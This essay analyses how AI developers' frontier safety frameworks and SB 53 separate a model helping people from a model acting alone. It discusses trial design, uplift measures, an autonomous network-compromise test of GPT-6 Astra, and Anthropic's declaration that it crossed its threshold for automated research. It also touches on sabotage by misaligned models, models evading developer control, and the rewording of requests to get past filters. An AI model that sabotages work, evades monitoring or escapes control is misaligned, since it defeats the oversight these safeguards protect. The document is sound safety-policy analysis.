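Some writers have estimated how much more productive researchers would have to become for progress to double. Cotra notes that better models come from larger training runs as well as better software, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Because testing ideas also takes computing power, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive to achieve this. The figure may by now be about ten, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. In July, Kwa used the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 and calculated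 that labour would have to be only 3.5 times as productive for a doubling.

If we assume that the AI does its work instantly, a tenfold increase means that it does 90 percent of the researchers' old work, while a 3.5-fold increase means 71 percent. So the same benchmark trend could leave people with either 10 or 29 percent of their old work per project. People could also stay involved in every step, if AI speeds up each one instead of taking some over.

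The qualitative findings are more useful for this question. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make major advances by itself in the core parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This suggests that people were still necessary for the steps that matter most, though AI may have replaced them in many smaller ones.

Records of how researchers spend their time could show where the bottleneck is. Kwa begins with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assume that they used to spend half of their time coding and that AI doesn't help with anything else. What happened to their working day then depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work:

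| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Overall gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The overall gain is nearly the same in each row, but the researchers spend their time very differently. In the top row, AI has made coding so fast that people spend most of their time on everything else, which is now the bottleneck. If code and other work were strict complements, code output could have risen at most twofold, by the same 1/(1 − s) formula with s = 1/2. An eightfold increase therefore rules out strict complementarity if the extra code is as useful as the old.

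In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this using a central estimate of 1.83, assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, and gets an overall gain of about two. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. Time records would have to be quite detailed, because someone who spends 17 percent of the week "coding" might be solving the hardest problems or approving whatever the agent wrote.

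An experiment could test this directly. Researchers at a lab would choose 200 projects to delegate and write a brief for each. In half of the projects, chosen at random, they could step in whenever they liked. In the other half, the agent would work alone until it finished. Other researchers, who didn't know which group each project was in, would judge whether the results were usable. The difference between the two groups' shares of usable results would measure what people contributed after writing the brief.

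The experiment would not require anyone to work without AI, but it would still have a version of METR's recruitment problem. Researchers would probably hold back the projects they most wanted to steer themselves, just as developers in METR's study held back the tasks they most wanted to give to an agent. The experiment would then make people look less necessary than they are. It would also leave out the choice of project, which researchers would have made before it began.

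## What the distinction implies for dangerous-capability thresholds

If agents in that experiment did as well alone as with researchers stepping in, the lab would have to rethink both its staffing and its safeguards. The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Some thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help, and others concern what a model could do by itself. An evaluation designed for one kind of threshold can fail to detect that a model has crossed the other.

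### Who acts in each threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones.

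In biology and chemistry, OpenAI classifies a model as High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. It classifies a model as Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with connected equipment and "without human intervention". The Critical threshold therefore covers both models that assist experts and models that operate alone.

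The cyber levels are mostly about automation. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model can attack hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal. For AI research, High means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical means the model is a superhuman research agent, or speeds up development so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

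Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds. One covers models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new ones.

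The policy describes a well-funded team, including people with recent PhDs, that uses the model to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The word "substitute" could mislead here, because the model replaces the specialist but complements the team. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the corresponding threshold in March 2025 was about uplift to moderately resourced state programmes.

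Anthropic's other two thresholds concern models that could carry out sabotage on their own and models that automate research. A company can cross the research threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress could double for reasons that plausibly include automation. People might still be essential in the second case. (Whether AI that only assists people counts is open to argument, because the policy contrasts automation with "general productivity".)

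Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks both concerned uplift large enough to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". That version also had separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and for automating a research team's work, and one for harmful manipulation, where the person is the target rather than the user. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that the April update merged the misalignment and AI research areas, and that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

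California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to set and publish their own capability thresholds, and it defines the catastrophic risks that these must address. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes with "no meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user.

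| Document | Help to a person | Action without a person | Either would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High biology and chemistry; High AI research | Critical cyber | Critical biology and chemistry; High cyber; Critical AI research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known weapons; new weapons | Sabotage by misaligned AI | Automated research |
| Google, September 2025 | Weapons; cyberattacks | Automating a research team; undermining human control | Accelerating AI research |
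| SB 53, September 2025 | Weapons | Cyberattacks and other crimes; evading control | None |

SB 53 separates substitution from complementarity most clearly. As a result, its cyber clause doesn't seem to cover an attack by a skilled hacker who uses a model at every step and supervises it closely, even if the attack does a billion dollars of damage. The weapons clause is ambiguous because "expert-level" describes the help, not the person who gets it, so the clause could cover help given to a novice or to someone who is already an expert.

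The documents also differ in what they compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and its threshold for known weapons gives no baseline. Since web searches now return some AI answers, a trial in 2026 will probably find less uplift than a comparison with 2021 tools would.

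None of these thresholds for how much a model helps a person gives a ratio or a success rate. The developer has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful", often by inference from whatever tests it has.

### From beating experts to helping novices

A model that beats experts on a test makes novices dangerous only if they can get its good answers out of it and carry them out. People often infer the danger from the test result alone. Suppose a model can produce a correct plan 90 percent of the time. A novice asks well enough to get the plan in half of those cases, and can carry out one in ten of the plans they get. The novice succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5 percent of the time.

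If the other two numbers stay the same, improving the model's test score from expert level to flawless would raise this to only 5 percent. But if the task is digital and an agent can carry out its own plan, the 0.1 becomes 1 and the novice succeeds 45 percent of the time, with no change in the test score.

The biology trials fit the first case. Novices with models outscored experts on some written tests, but few novices in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks, with or without a model. The inference is much safer for software. An agent can often tell that a step failed by running the program, and then try again, so the novice may need to supply only a goal.

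Even in software, a test of separate questions doesn't measure whether the model can combine the steps. Not all digital work gives such clear feedback. An agent can write a persuasive plan for a physical operation entirely on a computer, but if the plan is wrong, neither the agent nor the novice will find out until somebody tries it.

A developer that has only a comparison against experts could still use it as a warning. The comparison is cheap to run, and a model that knows less than experts about a subject probably can't do an expert's job in it. A model's passing the comparison is therefore a better reason to run a human trial than to expect an alarming result from one.

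### When a trial finds nothing

Concluding that a model is safe because people did no better with it requires a large enough trial, and many trials are too small. The laboratory trial in biology, one of the largest, couldn't rule out that the model doubled people's chances of success.

A trial can also be large enough to measure the average and still miss a few people who benefit greatly. Suppose that 5 percent of people succeed without the model. With it, the 2 percent who are very good at using AI have a 55 percent chance of success, and the rest still have a 5 percent chance. The average rises only from 5 to 6 percent. If 100 people in the trial have the model, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them is a skilled user. Attackers aren't a random sample, and those who keep trying for months may well become skilled users.

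Elicitation matters for the same reason, since attackers can spend longer learning to use a model than participants can. The trial's participants also need to resemble the people the threshold describes. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons mentions people with undergraduate science degrees. If a trial of people who studied English or film found no effect, Anthropic would learn little from it about people with science degrees.

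A trial's result also depends on the model's safeguards. If participants use the public version and it refuses to help, the trial has tested the model together with its filters. That is the right test of what ordinary users can do, but it doesn't show what someone could do by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running it without the filters. Anthropic's policy covers harm through its products and harm through theft, so Anthropic would need a result for each.

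The last requirement is that the model can't do the task alone. Suppose people succeed 5 percent of the time with or without the model, perhaps because they keep overruling it, while the model alone succeeds 60 percent of the time. The trial would correctly show no uplift, but anyone who let the model work undisturbed would succeed 60 percent of the time. Testing the model alone would reveal this.

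A null result can be strong evidence that a model doesn't yet make a task easier, though it isn't evidence about the next model. The evidence is strong if the trial is large, the participants resemble the people the threshold describes, the safeguards are off, participants have skilled help in using the model, and the model also fails at the task alone.

### When uplift is small

Even a precise finding of small uplift doesn't show that the risk is small. The number of additional successful attempts depends on how many people try (N) and how often they succeed without the model (H), as well as on the uplift ratio (U):

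extra successes = N × H × (U − 1)

These figures are invented:

| Who tries | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | U | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Experts | 50 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 10 |

The experts gain more than twice as many extra successes, although their ratio looks modest because they were already good at the task. If experts also choose more ambitious targets, the difference in harm would be even greater.

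Now suppose the model can do the task alone 60 percent of the time, the same rate as experts who use it. U for the experts is still 1.5, but the number of attempts, N, no longer depends on how many experts are willing to take part. One person with enough computing power could start 5,000 attempts, which would lead to 3,000 successes. This is not a forecast, since defenders would notice and adapt long before that. Uplift is therefore the wrong measure when a model can replace the person, because the danger then comes mainly from N.

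### A ratio or a success rate

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest uplift that should worry an evaluator. The case for a ratio is that it isolates what the AI adds. If 60 percent of people can already do something with a search engine, a model that raises this to 62 percent has changed little, even though the result exceeds an absolute limit of 50 percent. A ratio may also carry over better from a harmless stand-in to the dangerous task. People usually succeed less often at the dangerous task, so a success rate measured on the stand-in will be too high, but the ratio could be similar for both.

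The case for using a success rate is that it more closely tracks what we fear, which is people succeeding. Unlike a ratio, it also doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose 2 percent of people could do a task with the tools of 2021, 6 percent can do it with today's internet, and 10 percent can do it with a new model. The ratio is 5 against the first baseline but only 1.7 against the second, so the choice of baseline determines whether the model meets a fivefold threshold.

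Gradual progress makes this worse. If each new model raises success 1.6-fold over the last, no model crosses a fivefold threshold measured against its predecessor. Yet four such increases would take success from 2 to 13 percent, a 6.6-fold rise. A fixed baseline would capture the full rise, which is a good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to name a baseline year. Researchers must then recreate that year's tools for the control group, which gets harder as AI spreads through ordinary software.

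A changing baseline is still useful for deciding whether to release a model. A developer might compare its model with what rivals already offer and argue that it adds little risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis and places conditions on it. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report. This seems wise, because every developer could make the same argument about the others, and the total risk would keep rising.

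The difference in percentage points against a fixed baseline is probably the best single measure of how much a model helps a person. It doesn't become infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, and anyone with an estimate of N can multiply the two. Reporting the success rate beside it would show whether most people now succeed. Neither number works for a model that acts alone, so that case needs a separate limit on what the model can do without human help.

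### Novices or experts as the trigger

Those who favour novice uplift as the trigger for safeguards point out that novices far outnumber experts. Lack of skill has presumably stopped many people who would otherwise have caused harm, and a model that removes that barrier could make a large group dangerous at once. Most experts also have careers to lose. Novices are also easier to recruit for a trial.

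The argument for expert uplift is that experts can complete a project with a model's help because they notice when the model is wrong and can use an answer that is only partly right. A model could therefore make experts considerably more dangerous while novices still get stuck, and a developer that tested only novices would miss the increased danger. Experts are also the ones who might create something new, for which no published instructions exist.

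Whether novices or experts give the earlier warning depends on what the model contributes. Novices will improve first if it mainly supplies knowledge that experts already have, while experts will improve first if it produces a mix of good and bad ideas for someone else to sort. The biology exercises contain some evidence of both patterns, so relying on either group alone is risky.

It is also useful to test people whose skill falls between that of novices and experts. Suppose a task requires a skill of 100, and a model adds 15 points to everyone. A novice at 30 still fails, and an expert at 120 would have succeeded without the model. Only people between 85 and 100 go from failing to succeeding. Trials of typical novices and typical experts would both show no effect on success, even though the model enabled this middle group to do the task. Real skill isn't a single number, but if a developer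 can run only one trial, people who are nearly able to do the task are a sensible group to recruit.

To apply Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, evaluators need to test whether a good team with the model but no leading specialist can match a team that has the specialist but only the AI of 2023. Anthropic's crop disease exercise didn't test this, because the specialists' teams had the model too.

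### GPT-6 Astra alone in a simulated network

Two cases from late 2026 involve the other kind of threshold, which doesn't require any individual user to become more capable. In the first, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title compromised the network in every completed run, with no human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test on a small, weakly defended network.

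The institute didn't plant a route into Zero Energy for the models to find. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's design had gone through a security review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. All 12 runs succeeded, but that doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do this well about one time in 20. The difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters for judging danger, since an attacker can try again.

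The conditions of the test matter more. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. With the safeguards off, the result is a fair measure of ability but overstates what a member of the public could do with the released model. A real company with staff monitoring its network might stop some attacks. The head start makes the test weaker evidence about how an attack begins than about what follows, but a person might be able to provide a similar start, and then the model could do the rest.

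This score measures the AI alone, which is what a "without human intervention" threshold requires. A trial comparing skilled hackers with and without the model would have been much less informative. If the hackers can already break into such a network, the model would give them little uplift, and the trial would not show that the model can do it without them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are a reason not to rely only on tests of the AI alone. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. A model that completes each step 70 percent of the time gets through all ten in only 3 percent of runs. At 97 percent per step, it gets through in 74 percent. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the final score. Long before that jump, a person who could fix failed steps might have succeeded with the weaker model. If complementarity comes before automation in this way, testing people with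 the AI can reveal a danger that the AI's score alone doesn't.

OpenAI had acted before the institute published its result. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. Acting when danger can't be ruled out reverses the burden of proof, so a small trial that finds nothing does not justify waiting. However, a developer may restrict a model that turns out to be harmless, which also delays its use by defenders.

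### Anthropic's threshold, met in advance

In the second case, Anthropic decided that it had crossed its threshold for a doubling of AI progress before observing such a doubling. It announced this on 10 November in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with earlier versions. On 2 November, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

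Doubling here means achieving two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (nine times nine). In the policy, Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

The policy allows the company to "observe or expect" such a doubling, so it can decide in advance. It has good reason to, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and a company that waits for them may find out about an acceleration only afterwards. Anthropic admits in the filing that this has happened to it before. Security projects and monitoring systems also take months to build.

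Outsiders can't check an expectation, however. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, or name the models that would cause it. METR, which assessed the company's progress in the autumn, lists forecasts for future models among the things Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing. A company may also have legal reasons to mention every serious risk to investors, so the wording of a prospectus isn't the same kind of evidence as a measurement.

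Observation would not have settled the matter cleanly either. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, so a developer would do better to start strengthening its safeguards well below 2 than to try to determine exactly when it reaches 2.

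The case also shows that a mixed threshold can hide which of its conditions was met. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, says that the model doesn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, which is the other way to cross the threshold. It adds that Anthropic doesn't think this model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company expects AI to double the pace of progress, perhaps with its researchers as necessary as ever, but a reader who learned only that Anthropic had reached its threshold for automated research might conclude that AI now does the research by itself.

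### Safeguards for each finding

A developer that knows who or what the danger comes from can choose safeguards to match.

| Finding | Where the danger lies | Safeguards that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices do much better with the model | Many users who depend on its answers | Filters on requests and answers; action against accounts that misuse it |
| Experts do much better with it | A few users who need only part of the answer | Identity checks; monitoring across many conversations |
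| The model succeeds alone | Anyone who controls a copy, and the model itself | Protection of the weights; isolated test environments; monitoring of its actions |
| AI research accelerates | The developer's own use of the model | Logs of internal work; limits on insiders; outside review |

Filters work best against people who rely on the model most. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests, and a user can reword each one 20 times before losing the account. The user then has about a 64 percent chance of getting an answer to any single question. That is the chance of success for an expert who needs only one answer, but a novice who needs ten has about a 1 percent chance of getting them all.

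Developers face a difficulty because the experts who could do the most with a model also have the best legitimate reasons to ask for its help. Anthropic's protections against known weapons exempt trusted users from the filters, and many of these users will be such experts. The exemption makes sense if the company can check who they are and what they do, but it would be dangerous if all the evidence for it came from trials with novices.

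Filters also protect against people who would tell a capable model to act alone, if those people use it through the developer's product. For GPT-6.2 Astra, filters account for much of the gap between the institute's result and what the public can do. They do nothing once someone has stolen the weights, and they aren't designed to stop a model that misbehaves inside the developer's own systems. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry reflect these limits. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for known weapons, and security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers for new weapons and automated research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

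Some protection has to come from outside the developer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice holds whichever company's model attackers use, and whether or not a person is directing the model.

The risk from accelerated research lies mostly within the company, so restricting customers helps little. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans systematic tests of how its models behave, and an outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company already had several internal controls, including code review, sandboxes and monitoring of how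 staff and models use its systems.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause like this keeps a new model away from people who might misuse it. By itself, it doesn't address the threshold Anthropic had just announced, because a model withheld from the public can still speed up research inside the company.

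OpenAI's framework has a related weakness. According to a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber is the only area where reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model that reached only the High level for AI research would not trigger them, even if it did much of the work on its successor. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research topics but has not set thresholds for them.

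Mixed thresholds make it harder to tell whether a developer has chosen the right safeguards. If OpenAI announced that a model was Critical in biology, outsiders would not know whether to look for better checks on expert users or controls on automated laboratory equipment. The company could solve this by stating which half of the threshold the model had crossed, and whether the evidence came from people using the model or from the model alone.
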